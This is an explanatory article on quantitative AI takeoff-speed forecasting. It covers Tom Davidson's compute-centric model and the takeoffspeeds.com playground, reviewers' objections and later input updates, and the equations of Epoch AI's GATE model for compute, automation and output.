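The median takeoff lasts 2.9 years, compared with five in the default run, even though the dates of full automation are less than a year apart. Davidson attributes about one year of the difference to the smaller median gap. Another year comes from runs in which AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI is already speeding up its own development when the takeoff begins.

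Epoch calculates the percentiles separately for each quantity, so a row in the table doesn't describe a single run. The median year for automating 20% of tasks is 2038.3, and for 100% it is 2043.3. These dates are five years apart, but the median takeoff lasts 2.9 years. A few very long takeoffs pull the mean up to 5.1 years.

Takeoff in AI research runs from 20% to 100% of the tasks in hardware and software research. Its median length is 4.3 years, longer than for the whole economy. AI reaches 20% of research tasks about a year and a half before it reaches 20% of tasks in the whole economy, when there is less AI help to speed up progress, and the two takeoffs end at almost the same time.

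The analysis also tracks GWP growth. Ten years before full automation, the median doubling time of GWP is 21 years, which is roughly today's rate. Five years before, it is 8.4 years, and two years before, it is 2.4 years, or growth of about 33% a year, just past the threshold for explosive growth. In the last year, GWP doubles in about eight months. Davidson thinks these growth rates are too high, because the FTM has no delay between developing an AI and putting it to work.

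*Monte Carlo analysis* also gives a 74% probability of "slow takeoff", even though its median takeoff lasts only 2.9 years. The 74% figure is probably based on a definition by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, which Davidson discusses in *Takeoff speeds report*. Under that definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles within one year. This can happen even if AI goes from 20% to 100% of tasks in three years.

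Lowering the median training requirement by five orders of magnitude brings the median date forward by almost ten years and shortens the median takeoff by 1.2 years. This cuts both the time from 2023 to the median date and the length of the takeoff by a little under half. The takeoff shortens this much because low requirements come with narrow gaps in the Monte Carlo analysis. A playground user who lowers the requirement without changing the gap won't see takeoff shorten as much.

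### Which inputs matter most

To find the most influential inputs, Epoch moved each one from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others at their best guesses. The program then sorted the inputs by how much the length of the takeoff changed. Davidson ranks them as follows:

1. the training requirement
2. the FLOP gap
3. the penalty for doing research in parallel
4. the returns to software research
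5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. how much the remaining human tasks hold up research
7. how far extra thinking time can replace training

The training requirement and the FLOP gap rank highest partly because nobody has measured them, so their ranges are very wide. An input that people know precisely would rank low in this test even if the model were very sensitive to it.

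The parallel research penalty, written λ in the research equation, matters because AI contributes to research mostly by adding huge numbers of researchers. For illustration, if AI makes research input ten times larger, progress at first becomes five times faster when λ is 0.7, but only 2.5 times faster when λ is 0.4. While people still do part of the work, what the AI researchers can achieve also depends on how much the human tasks hold up research.

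Epoch itself calls this analysis superficial. Changing one input at a time can't show how inputs interact, and some clearly do. For instance, how well research can absorb extra workers matters less if AI does little of the research.

The timelines analysis, the last of the four, compares nine scenarios, according to the repository: conservative, best-guess and aggressive inputs, each under short, medium and long timelines. A separate sheet sets the training requirement and the gap for each timeline. Users can therefore compare a fast and a slow takeoff without also changing how hard AGI is to build, whereas the Monte Carlo analysis mixes the two.

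### What no setting changes

A user can choose how strongly scarce tasks limit output but can't replace the CES functions with another form. No setting lets AI affect total factor productivity or the growth of the human workforce.

Tasks always become automatable in the same order. The user sets the requirement for automating all tasks and the gap between that and the requirement for 20% of them, and the program calculates the rest of the curve. Apart from the separate setting for AI research, the user can't make one occupation harder to automate and another easier. Training data isn't a separate input either, so takeoff could be longer than the FTM shows if good data is slow to produce, or shorter if it is quick to produce. Davidson suggests that a fuller model might measure a gap in compute and data together.

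A user can make spending grow faster or slower but can't tie it to AI companies' profits. The model description includes labour, capital, compute and the world's largest training run, but no companies, governments or laws. So the playground can't show one developer pulling ahead of another, or two countries racing. Someone who expects strict regulation could enter slower growth in spending after the wake-up, but the slower rate would apply to every later year, whereas a real law might delay some uses of AI and not others.

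Progress in the FTM is also smooth. Davidson gives about a 6% chance to a large jump around human level, meaning more than ten years of progress at earlier rates happening at once. Setting a very narrow FLOP gap approximates some jumps, but not all. No setting reproduces a case where AI does, say, 20% of tasks for years and then a discovery lets it leap across a wide gap.

The model also omits delays in adopting AI and in moving workers to other tasks. Davidson expects slow adoption to matter less in AI laboratories and chip factories, which have no customers to win over and face fewer rules. To account for these gaps, he adjusted his own forecast by making takeoff about 30% longer in general and adding ten percentage points to the chance that it takes less than a year. His median is still three years, but his 10th and 90th percentiles are 0.3 and 20 years, compared with 0.8 and 12.5 in the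 Monte Carlo analysis.

The playground can give the year when AI could add $10 trillion to the world economy or do 30% of research, but it has no variable for whether AI is better than people at persuasion or deception, or whether AI understands its own situation. Davidson thinks, though, that such abilities may go along with the ones the playground does measure.

### The site since 2023

In spring 2026, the site's description and results pages were still online, on a development server, and its code was still public. A notice on the code describes it as a work in progress and advises against reading it for now. Coefficient Giving hosts Davidson's report on its website.

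The Monte Carlo results on the site match those in the 2023 report to the decimal, and the median training requirement is still about 10^36 FLOP. Epoch does not appear to have rerun the analysis with newer data on spending, chips or algorithms. Anyone who wants probabilities based on newer evidence has to run the Monte Carlo program with their own inputs.

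## How forecasters and reviewers used and disputed takeoffspeeds.com

Within minutes of Davidson posting his draft in January 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo published a playground run with inputs of his own. Kokotajlo, a forecaster, had written most of the explanation of the model in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Almost two years earlier he had written a story about how AI might develop over the next five years, and at the time he thought AGI would take about 3 × 10^29 FLOP to train. To compare the playground with his story, he loaded the best-guess preset and suggested three changes:

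- Lower the training requirement from 10^36 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP.
- Raise the returns to software research from 1.25 to 2.5, which he thought fitted the measured progress better.
- Narrow the FLOP gap from 4 OOMs to 2, because a low requirement leaves less room for a wide gap.

In the resulting run, AI automates 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and growth runs away in mid-2028, about when Kokotajlo had expected. The match is weak evidence for 2028 because the story and the run use the same training requirement, but it means his dates were compatible with most of Davidson's other assumptions.

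In his own experiments, Davidson held the training requirement fixed and found that making the takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by three years. He also found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years unless AGI needs at least 10^38 FLOP.

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the report later in 2023. He had previously called this kind of scenario a "slow takeoff", and he took from Davidson that progress can be gradual and still very fast. In the playground, he found that changing the training requirement easily moves the date of AGI, but that the steep rise in software efficiency around that date is hard to remove. It disappeared when he set λ close to zero, so that extra AI researchers add almost nothing, or when he set "labor substitution R&D" close to zero. Alexander guessed that the second setting was ρ, but a ρ near zero weakens bottlenecks. The effect he saw is what an elasticity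 of substitution near zero would produce. The "conservative" preset also removed the steep rise, even with those two settings back to normal, and he couldn't find out which input was responsible.

Alexander suspected that forecasters adjust their inputs, perhaps without noticing, until the answer matches prevailing opinion. They have many ways to do this in a model with sixteen main inputs and about fifty others, and its answer of 2043 was close to what people already expected. He trusted the estimated length of the takeoff more, because there was no prevailing opinion for it to match. He also noticed that Cotra had by then moved her own median to 2040, earlier than the FTM's, even though the FTM adds AI's help with research to her method and so should give earlier dates than hers.

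People have also compared the site's probabilities with other forecasts. In a discussion under *A compute based framework for thinking about the future*, one participant compared Epoch's aggressive Monte Carlo analysis, which gives about a 28% chance of full automation before 2030, with another forecaster's 2%. Their median training requirements were only about one order of magnitude apart, at 10^31 and 10^32 FLOP. The participant doubted that this gap explained much of the difference in probability, although the site's figure is for AGI and the forecaster's was for transformative AI. If the participant was right, most of the disagreement was about something else, such as how fast spending grows or how much AI speeds up research.

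### Objections a user can meet by changing an input

In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson thanks 27 people for their feedback. One written review, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, is public. The reviewer read a draft, thought it was close to the best that this kind of analysis can do, and rated each objection by severity.

Several critics thought the training requirement was far too high. Jacob Pfau, who commented on Davidson's post, believed that most AI safety researchers would put it between 10^29 and 10^33 FLOP, which makes the default of 10^36 an outlier, though he had no survey to support this. He complained that funders treated Cotra's weighting of her biological anchors as a justified default, when it was an arbitrary choice that recent evidence should have changed. The reviewer didn't trust comparisons with the brain at all, because artificial networks have less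 noise and faster serial processing than brains and learn by a different method. The reviewer wouldn't have been surprised if artificial networks could match the brain with 1% of its cortical synapses, which would have put the AI of the time within one order of magnitude of matching it.

A user who thinks the requirement is too high can lower it. Davidson writes in his post that a median requirement of about 10^31 would raise his probability of a takeoff shorter than a year from 25% to 40%, and of one shorter than three years from 50% to 70%. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, had gone through Cotra's spreadsheet and found that this input explained most of their disagreement. The commenter wanted critics to argue about specific training runs and say why one with 12 orders of magnitude more compute would or wouldn't produce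 AGI.

The reviewer objected mainly to the evidence for the FLOP gap, which is meant to measure the distance between the economically useful tasks that are easiest for AI and those that are hardest. Some of Davidson's evidence concerns progress within a single field, such as the compute needed to go from beginner to champion at Go. The reviewer thought this was the wrong thing to measure, because AI had covered the whole human range in some fields before it entered that range in others. Most of the range between beginner and champion at Go also has no economic value, because only the very best players earn a living from the game.

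The reviewer also objected to averaging the evidence, because several pieces of it only set a minimum. If one suggests a gap of at least 2 OOMs and another a gap of at least 4, the gap is at least 4, but the average is 3. Some differences might even add up. If language tasks span 4 OOMs, and tasks that AI has to learn by trial and error need 4 OOMs more, the full gap could be 8. From differences between domains, the draft estimated a gap of about 4 OOMs. The published report estimates about 5, but it still counts progress within single fields. A user who agrees with the reviewer can widen the gap.

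The reviewer also objected that, in the draft, extra runtime compute couldn't make up for a smaller training run. They wanted this trade-off switched on, with a limit of about three orders of magnitude. The published model does include the trade-off.

Benjamin Hilton, another commenter on Davidson's post, asked what would happen if the model used a Cobb-Douglas production function. This is the standard function in economics and the special case of CES in which ρ is zero. Davidson replied that takeoff would be faster, because the tasks AI can't do would be less of a bottleneck. A user can approximate this case by moving ρ towards zero.

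Users can partly adjust hardware delays. The default delay between a chip's design and its commercial release is one year. The conservative value is 2.5 years, roughly the time needed to build a new chip factory, and the aggressive value is zero. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that a sudden jump in chip designs might also require new factories for the machines used in chip factories. Davidson agreed that this could lengthen the delay, and said that longer delays would make software relatively more important to the takeoff.

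### Objections to the equations

Hilton first asked about incentives. When AI automates a task, the task's price and share of the economy fall, and people who lose their jobs have less to spend. He expected these effects to weaken the profit motive for further automation and slow the takeoff.

Davidson answered that the CES functions already include the Baumol effect and falling prices. If AI multiplies the number of therapists by 100, the value of therapy in the model rises much less than a hundredfold. He conceded the point on unemployment, since the model moves workers to other tasks immediately. But he thought this mattered less for AI research, which drives most of the takeoff, because AI is more likely to take over parts of research jobs than whole jobs. He also called the missing profit motive a significant weakness. AI companies might capture so little of the value they create that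 they can't raise money for training runs above, say, $5 billion, even after investors recognize AI's potential. A playground user can enter slower growth in spending, but has to work out the right rate outside the model. Epoch was already working on a model in which investment depends on expected profits.

Hilton also doubted the semi-endogenous growth theory behind the research equation, in which steady progress needs ever more research. Hilton argued that semi-endogenous models usually assume exponential population growth, which is unlikely to continue, and that they have little empirical support. Davidson replied that the studies Hilton cited mostly tested other theories or addressed other questions. One criticised fully endogenous growth theory, in which a permanent policy change can permanently change the growth rate. Another drew on the rapid growth of Asian economies that were catching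 up with richer ones, whereas semi-endogenous models describe growth at the technological frontier.

In favor of the equation, he argued that it naturally extends a trend line. If research input keeps growing at its past rate, the equation reproduces the past rate of progress. If input grows faster, because of higher spending or AI researchers, a plain trend line would underestimate progress, and the equation corrects for that. He accepted that someone might distrust any method that predicts technology from research spending, and said he had used wide ranges for the returns to research for this reason. Those ranges help if the true return is higher or lower than the default, but not if progress depends on something other than research input. The worry about population matters less for the playground, because the user sets the growth of the research workforce and the number of AI researchers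 depends on computing power, not births.

Hilton's last objection was that the argument might prove too much. The industrial revolution automated perhaps 70% of the work that people did before it, and no explosive takeoff followed. Davidson agreed with the history but didn't think it undermined the report. He wrote that people may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700 with methods that came nowhere near automating all of them, and that AI might automate the first 20% of today's tasks in the same way. In the playground, this would mean a wide FLOP gap.

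The reviewer's most technical objection was to effective compute itself. The FTM multiplies compute by software efficiency, so a better algorithm is worth the same factor at any scale. But a 2021 comparison by Droppo and Elibol of two kinds of neural network, LSTMs and the newer transformers, found that the transformers' advantage grew with scale. Their error fell faster as compute increased, and the two curves crossed at about 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP. Above that point, a transformer trained with C FLOP matches an LSTM trained with more compute by a factor of

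(C / 3.5 × 10^18)^0.18

The advantage is a factor of about 10 at 10^24 FLOP and about 1,400 at 10^36, the scale of Davidson's AGI. Measuring it at 10^24 would therefore underestimate it roughly 150-fold at the larger scale. With three such advances, the estimate would be off by a factor of several million. The reviewer suggested raising compute to the power of software quality instead of multiplying the two. The evidence comes from one pair of designs and is extrapolated across 12 orders of magnitude, so the size of the error is speculative. A user of the simulator can imitate faster progress by raising the returns to software research, but can't make an algorithm's benefit depend on scale.

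The same reviewer doubted that progress would be smooth. The reviewer thought chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering, was a qualitative change that measures of algorithmic efficiency don't capture, and that a few more tricks like it could lead to AGI within years. Without such tricks, the reviewer expected a slower takeoff than Davidson did, because of the wider FLOP gap. Davidson replied to Hilton that the Monte Carlo analysis leaves out most jumps in progress, so correcting for them could only make takeoff faster.

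Modelling delays in using AI also requires new equations. Davidson treated the difficulty of automating only part of a job as a reason for a narrower FLOP gap. The reviewer accepted that this difficulty and a narrower gap both shorten the takeoff, but thought the dynamics could look completely different. Runaway software growth requires each improvement to come into use almost immediately. If every improvement takes at least three months to deploy, that delay limits how far growth can accelerate, however narrow the gap.

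Distrust of AI could also delay automation. A LessWrong commenter argued that people would have to trust AI systems a great deal before handing over nearly all AI research to them, and that by then AI safety research might already be automated. Davidson agreed that checking the AI's work could be among the last human tasks. But he thought laboratories might find other ways to establish trust, such as splitting the work into narrow tasks or having different AIs check each other, or might go ahead without it. His milestones also describe what AI could readily automate, so a laboratory that holds back only out of distrust has still reached them.

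Davidson told Hilton that leaving out the cost of data felt like a significant limitation. A LessWrong commenter applied the point to Davidson's claim that superintelligence would follow AGI within a year. The commenter argued that current language models learn from human-written text, and that going far beyond human level might need a huge body of superhuman science and engineering. Producing it would require real experiments, which take time.

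### How the 2023 inputs have aged

The reviewer asked for a test of the whole model, for example by starting it in 2012 and comparing ten years of its output with what happened. *Takeoff speeds update*, a post from early 2025, made a narrower comparison by putting Epoch's newer estimates into the playground. Its author discussed the work with Davidson.

The table compares yearly growth for the largest training run in the original settings and in Epoch's newer estimates. The middle column takes the figures for the previous decade from Davidson's 2023 slides and converts them from orders of magnitude into multiples.

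| Input | Original playground settings | Decade before 2023 | Epoch estimates used in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | About 1.9× | 3.2× | 2.5× |
| Computation per dollar | Very slow growth | 1.3× | 1.35× to 1.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2× to 1.3× | 2.5× | 3× |
| Effective compute | About 2.5× | 10× | About 12× |

Growth of 2.5× a year adds 0.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and growth of 12× adds almost 1.1. Without help from AI, developers would cross a gap of 4 OOMs in ten years at the slower rate and in under four at the faster one. The newer estimates are close to the trend Davidson already knew about, so the original settings were wrong mainly because they assumed a slowdown that hadn't come by 2025. Much of the difference comes from algorithms, whose efficiency doubles every seven or eight months at 3× a year but roughly every three years at the original settings.

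To match this faster progress, the update keeps the return to software research at 1.25 and makes research input grow 2.4-fold a year, which improves software about 3-fold a year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). Kokotajlo had instead doubled the return to 2.5. The choice matters once AI does the research, because a tenfold increase in cumulative input improves software 18-fold at a return of 1.25 and more than 300-fold at 2.5.

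The update bases its training requirement on a guess about existing AI instead of a comparison with the brain. It starts from the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it estimates at roughly 10^27 effective FLOP and assumes could do 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's estimates imply that going from 1% to 20% of tasks takes 2 OOMs, and going from 20% to 100% takes 4 more. If equal proportional increases in the share of tasks take equal numbers of OOMs, 2.5% is about 0.6 OOMs above the 1% level, which leaves 5.4 OOMs to full automation. That gives about 2.5 × 10^32 effective FLOP. The update uses 2 × 10^32, nearly 4 OOMs below the default.

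The 2.5% guess has some indirect support. In November 2024 METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, found that the best AI systems scored about as well on research engineering tasks as people who worked on them for four hours, though people gained more from extra time. As a check, the author reasoned that automating 1% of a researcher's work should be worth about $500 a month to someone earning $500,000 a year, which seemed plausible. The requirement isn't very sensitive to the guess, since the same arithmetic gives 10^33 for 1% and about 3 × 10^31 for 10%.

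It is much more sensitive to the FLOP gap, which Davidson had estimated partly from brains, so the update reduces the dependence on biology less than it seems to. The calculation also infers the requirement for all tasks in the economy from a share of AI research tasks. If research tasks are easier to automate, as Davidson assumes, the true requirement is higher than 2 × 10^32.

The update gives 2040 as the original date of full automation, three years before the median date in Davidson's report, so its results are best compared with that 2040 date. Epoch's growth rates alone move the date to late 2034, the lower requirement alone moves it to 2032, and both together move it to late 2028. With both changes, the effective compute of the largest training run grows by about 10 orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation, after growing by 5 from 2022 to 2028.

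The author then worked out three scenarios in a spreadsheet, because the playground doesn't allow fine adjustments. The spreadsheet left out most of the feedback from AI to research and to the economy.

| Scenario | AI research tasks that 2024 AI can do | Gap from 1% to 100% | Growth in compute and algorithms | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 OOMs | Continues at current rates | 2026 |
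| Central | 2.5% | 6 OOMs | Slows modestly | 2027 to 2028 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 OOMs | Slows sharply | About 2035 |

The mean date is 2030. The author regards the new growth rates as uncontroversial and the new requirement as debatable.

The slowdown in the central scenario comes from limits on spending. If spending kept growing at the same pace, each leading company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for its training data centres soon after 2030. The scenario assumes that the data centres for training runs in 2027 will cost about $10 billion, though its author later conceded in the comments that they would very likely cost more. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, but Epoch estimates that training GPT-4.5 cost only $400 million, so the cost of a single run is a poor guide to what a company has to spend.

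The playground has no settings for other limits. The author expects energy supply to constrain training runs at around 10^29 physical FLOP, data at around 10^30, and communication within data centres at around 10^31. GPT-4 used about 3 × 10^25, which leaves roughly 3.5 to 5.5 orders of magnitude of growth in physical compute before these limits apply.

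## The equations of Epoch's GATE model

Epoch AI published GATE on 21 March 2025. Unlike the playground, it has a physical limit on total computation. The bigger change is that an imaginary planner who can see the whole future chooses every investment to give people the best possible consumption over time, whereas spending in the FTM grows at set rates. This addresses a limitation Davidson had complained about in the FTM, his own model, where investors couldn't act on what they expected.

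*GATE* splits the loop from investment to output and back into three modules: compute, automation and production.

### Buying chips

The stock of physical compute, Q, is the number of FLOP that the world's AI chips can do in a year. It changes like this:

yearly change in Q = I_q · H − 0.3 · Q

H is hardware efficiency, the FLOP per year that a dollar of chips provides. Epoch bases its starting value of 10^18 on Nvidia's H100 chip, which costs about $40,000 and does 10^15 FLOP per second. I_q is the value of the new chips at that price. The last term is depreciation. Epoch bases the rate on the Titan supercomputer, whose processors lasted 2.8 years on average before failing.

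Buying chips quickly costs more than their list price, because factories and their suppliers can't expand overnight. The planner's actual bill is

I_Q = Q / (χ · a · H) · ( (1 + a · I_q · H / Q)^χ − 1 )

The term I_q · H / Q is the year's new chips as a share of the existing stock. The timescale a is two years, because 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 took 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production, depending on the region. The exponent χ sets how steeply costs rise. Its default of 4 is a judgement: Epoch uses 2 for ordinary capital and reasons that the supply chain for AI chips is much harder to expand.

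The next table applies the formula to a stock of 10^28 FLOP a year, Epoch's starting figure for the compute available to run AI. Doubling that stock would cost $10 billion at list price.

| New chips in one year, as a share of the stock | List price | Cost in GATE |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (replaces what wears out) | $3 billion | $7 billion |
| 100% | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| 130% | $13 billion | $209 billion |
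| 500% | $50 billion | $18 trillion |
| 1,000% | $100 billion | $243 trillion |

The cost in the third row is close to the $200 billion that Epoch estimates the world was already spending on AI compute. The cost in the last row is more than twice the world's yearly output. Because the cost depends on new chips relative to the existing stock, each expansion makes the next one cheaper, so a planner who wants a huge stock later does better to expand every year than to wait.

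Ordinary capital has the same kind of adjustment costs, but they are much lower. Adding 100% to the stock of buildings and machines in a year costs 1.5 times the list price, compared with ten times for chips. In an example in Epoch's documentation, about 70% of an investment equal to the whole capital stock in one year is lost to adjustment costs. Under the equation, about 73% becomes capital and 27% is lost, so the example seems to have the two shares reversed.

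### Limits on heat and efficiency

Computers turn energy into heat, and the Earth can only shed so much of it. GATE therefore reduces the physical stock to a usable stock:

usable compute = Q / (1 + Q / C_L)

The limit C_L is 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year. Epoch gets it by multiplying the best energy efficiency today's type of chip could reach, about 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, by 1% of the energy the Earth gives off in a year. When the stock Q is a tenth of the limit, 9% of the stock is unusable, and when Q equals the limit, half is. The stock starts ten orders of magnitude below the limit, so the heat term makes no difference for a long time. Even with the best chips possible in the model, a stock as large as C_L would cost $2 quadrillion at list price, about 18 times today's GWP.

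The ceilings on efficiency take effect much sooner. Research raises hardware and software efficiency by the equation both simulators share, but GATE multiplies each growth rate by

Λ = (log maximum − log current level) / (log maximum − log starting level)

Software starts at 1 and can reach 10,000. After a tenfold improvement, Λ is 0.75, so the same research effort produces a quarter less growth than it would without the ceiling. After a hundredfold improvement, Λ is 0.5. Hardware can reach 10^23 FLOP a year per dollar, 100,000 times its starting value, and each tenfold improvement lowers Λ by 0.2. If both reached their maximums, a dollar of chips would do a billion times as much effective computation as it did in 2025.

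The software ceiling is largely a guess. Epoch AI considered a calculation from image recognition, which suggests room for about 10 orders of magnitude of improvement, and a comparison with the human brain, which suggests 12. It chose four because algorithms improved by roughly that much in the decade after 2014 and could plausibly do so again.

Epoch's paper and its current documentation also differ on how much progress a research dollar buys. Both set λ at 0.14, which is 0.4, estimated from the development of the chess program Stockfish, times 0.35, because extra money partly raises prices instead of buying more research. The documentation sets the returns λ/φ at 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. The paper calculates φ from 0.4 instead of 0.14, which gives 0.077 for hardware and 0.32 for software and reduces the returns to money to 1.8 and 0.44. Doubling research spending eventually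 multiplies software efficiency by 2.4 with the documentation's values and by 1.35 with the paper's. The documentation lists λ/φ itself as an input, so the sandbox presumably uses the higher values.

Effective compute is usable compute multiplied by software efficiency, S. While the heat limit is far away, it changes like this:

yearly change in C = C · (growth rate of S) − 0.3 · C + I_q · H · S

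Software progress therefore applies to the whole stock, while hardware progress applies only to the last term, which covers new purchases. In a review published by Epoch AI, Ben Golub praised this distinction as true to how the industry works. Hardware progress still spreads through the stock fairly quickly in GATE, because half of the old chips wear out in about two years.

### From training compute to automated tasks

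The planner divides effective compute between training AI and running it. All training compute goes into one continuous run, C_T, which grows each year by the amount the planner allocates to training. Real developers train many separate models, but Epoch argues that when training compute grows exponentially, the latest additions make up most of the total. If developers used ten times more every year, all earlier years combined would equal about 11% of the latest one. The model depreciates chips but not accumulated training compute.

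GATE expresses the trade-off between training and runtime compute as

C_(T+ι) = C_T · ι^(1/m)

The largest useful increase in runtime, ι, is 10^5 by default, and m is 2, so the multiplier is 10^(5/2), or about 316. This adds 2.5 orders of magnitude to the training run.

The adjusted figure determines f, the share of tasks that AI can do. Below a threshold, f stays at its starting value. Above it, f rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute until it reaches 1:

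f = f_start + (1 − f_start) · (log C_(T+ι) − log C_start) / (log C_full − log C_start)

C_full is the training requirement, 10^36.5 FLOP. The user sets C_start indirectly, by choosing the FLOP gap as a fraction of the distance between the largest training run at the start and the requirement. Epoch's starting run is 5 × 10^25 (10^25.7) FLOP, its estimate for Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra. The distance is therefore 10.8 orders of magnitude, and the default fraction of 0.55 makes the gap 5.94. Automation begins to rise at C_start, which is 10^(36.5 − 5.94), or about 10^30.6 FLOP.

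Because runtime compute provides 2.5 of those orders of magnitude, a training run of about 10^28.1 FLOP is enough, roughly 230 times the compute used to train Gemini Ultra. From there the table follows the default map, in which each extra order of magnitude of training compute adds about 15 percentage points to the share of tasks automated.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Adjusted compute (effective FLOP) | Training run needed | Multiple of the starting run |
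|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10^30.6 | 10^28.1 | 230 |
| 20% | 10^31.2 | 10^28.7 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 10^31.9 | 10^29.4 | 4,800 |
| 50% | 10^33.2 | 10^30.7 | 100,000 |
| 75% | 10^34.9 | 10^32.4 | 4.5 million |
| 100% | 10^36.5 | 10^34.0 | 200 million |

The first row shows 10% because f_start is 10%, even though the run of early 2025 comes to only 10^28.2 with the runtime adjustment, well short of 10^30.6. These are tasks that computers had already taken over, such as reading printed characters. Epoch needed some automated tasks at the start because otherwise the compute for running AI would have no value. It chose the share that makes spending on computing in the model match its actual share of GWP, about 0.1% by the 2000s. It also cites an estimate by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that automation shifted the work people do by about 10% between 1987 and 2017. The threshold near 10^30.6 is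 therefore where automation starts to rise above 10%, and more training below it adds no tasks.

Because GATE measures the gap as a fraction, the gap narrows automatically when a user lowers the training requirement, whereas in the playground the user has to narrow it separately. In GATE, a requirement of 10^33 gives a gap of 4.0 OOMs, and one of 10^41 gives 8.4. Davidson's gap runs from 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, while GATE's starts at 10% and also covers physical tasks. Going from 20% to 100% takes 5.3 OOMs in GATE's default map, compared with 4 in the playground.

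### What an AI worker costs to run

Being able to do a task is not enough, because someone also has to pay for the computation. GATE numbers tasks from i = 0, the easiest, to i = 1, the hardest, and the minimum cost of one AI worker is

10^(15 + 9i) effective FLOP a year

Epoch bases the easy end on character recognition. Early systems used about a million operations to read one character, so reading 20 characters a second for a year takes 6 × 10^14 operations, which Epoch rounds up to 10^15. For the hard end, Epoch starts from an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, or 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year. It then adds one to two orders of magnitude because brains are so efficient, which gives 10^24.

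The number of AI workers on a task is the compute allocated to it divided by the compute each worker needs. The table shows how many AI workers the starting stock of 10^28 FLOP a year could support if the planner used all of it on tasks of one difficulty.

| Task difficulty, i | FLOP per AI worker per year | AI workers from 10^28 FLOP a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^15 | 10 trillion |
| 0.1 | 8 × 10^15 | 1.3 trillion |
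| 0.25 | 1.8 × 10^17 | 56 billion |
| 0.5 | 3.2 × 10^19 | 316 million |
| 0.75 | 5.6 × 10^21 | 1.8 million |
| 1 | 10^24 | 10,000 |

The world has about 3.6 billion human workers, so at the start compute is abundant for the tasks AI can already do but would be very scarce for the hardest ones.

The minimum cost applies only when the training run is large enough for the task without extra runtime. Otherwise, GATE multiplies the cost by

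(training compute the task needs / C_T)^m

A task in the middle, at i = 0.5, needs 10^33.2 effective FLOP of training, but AI can first do it when the training run reaches 10^30.7, with extra runtime compute making up for the other 2.5 orders of magnitude. This multiplies the runtime compute by (10^2.5)^2, or 100,000, so one AI worker needs 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP a year instead of 3.2 × 10^19. If people are spread evenly over all tasks, about 36 million of them work on any 1% of tasks. Replacing the 36 million whose tasks are near i = 0.5 would take about 10^32 FLOP a year, more than 20 times all the compute used for training until then. Each tenfold increase in training compute cuts the runtime compute a hundredfold, so it falls to its minimum when the run reaches 10^33.2.

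In the FTM, the runtime requirement rarely matters at the best-guess settings. GATE's planner must consider this requirement for every newly feasible task, and can leave a task to people until AI gets cheaper.

Once the planner has decided how much compute goes into running AI, a formula divides it among the tasks so that the last FLOP in each adds the same amount to effective labour. If AI does two tasks alone and one needs ten times as much compute per AI worker, then with the default substitution parameter of −0.65 that task gets about a quarter as many AI workers but 2.5 times as much compute. People move freely to the tasks AI doesn't do, unless the user switches on an add-on that keeps them where they are.

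### From workers to output

The CES formula combines people and AI workers on all tasks into effective labour, T. Output is then

Y = A · T^(1−α−μ) · K^α · F^μ

K is ordinary capital, worth $450 trillion at the start. F is a factor in fixed supply, such as land. The exponent α is 0.35 and μ is 0 by default, so F has no effect on output unless the user raises μ. With these values, doubling effective labour alone raises output by 57%, doubling capital alone raises it by 27%, and doubling both doubles output. If μ were 0.1, doubling labour and capital would raise output by only 87%.

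This is a Cobb-Douglas function, the kind Benjamin Hilton had asked Davidson about, but GATE uses it only to combine labour and capital. Within T, a shortage of one task still limits how much the others add to output. If AI supplies unlimited labour for half of the tasks and people move to the other half, effective labour rises 5.8-fold and output 3.1-fold with the same capital. If AI does 90% of the tasks, output rises about 45-fold.

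After full automation, the formula sets no limit on how far AI labour can raise output. A hundredfold increase in T gives 20 times the output with no new machines, and a larger increase gives more. GATE's assumption is more generous than the FTM's, which has a ceiling of about four to six times the starting output. The difference matters most for physical work. Epoch concedes in its launch post for *GATE* that AI would probably need equipment such as robots for some of the tasks it takes over in the model.

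Total factor productivity, A, is constant in GATE, so without AI the economy would in the long run grow only as fast as its workforce, by 0.25% a year, compared with about 3% in the FTM. AI can't raise A in either model. Epoch thinks that leaving out AI's effect on A may make its growth estimates too low. But if AI could raise A, growth would accelerate without limit for many settings, so future consumption would become infinite and the planner would have nothing sensible to maximise.

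With A constant, growth comes from accumulating inputs. People can build more machines and chips but can't quickly add more workers, so human labour limits growth until AI can do all the tasks. After that, chips supply the labour too, and all the inputs can grow together. Economists call this an AK economy, in which growth settles at a steady rate instead of continuing to accelerate.

### The planner

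Each year the planner decides how much of GWP goes to consumption, chips, ordinary capital, hardware research and software research, and how much compute goes to training. The goal is to maximise

∫ e^(−(β − g)t) · (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person and g is the population growth rate, 0.25% a year. The discount rate β is 5%, so the planner values each year slightly less than the one before. The exponent η, 1.45 by default, makes an extra dollar worth less to people who already consume more. When consumption per person doubles, the value of another dollar falls by 63%, and when it rises tenfold, by 96%.

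This discourages investment. If consumption per person will be ten times higher in ten years, a dollar taken from consumption today must add about $46 to consumption then to be worth it. If consumption only doubles, $4.50 is enough. A planner who expects AI to make everyone rich is therefore less willing to make people save for it, and will invest heavily only if the return is enormous.

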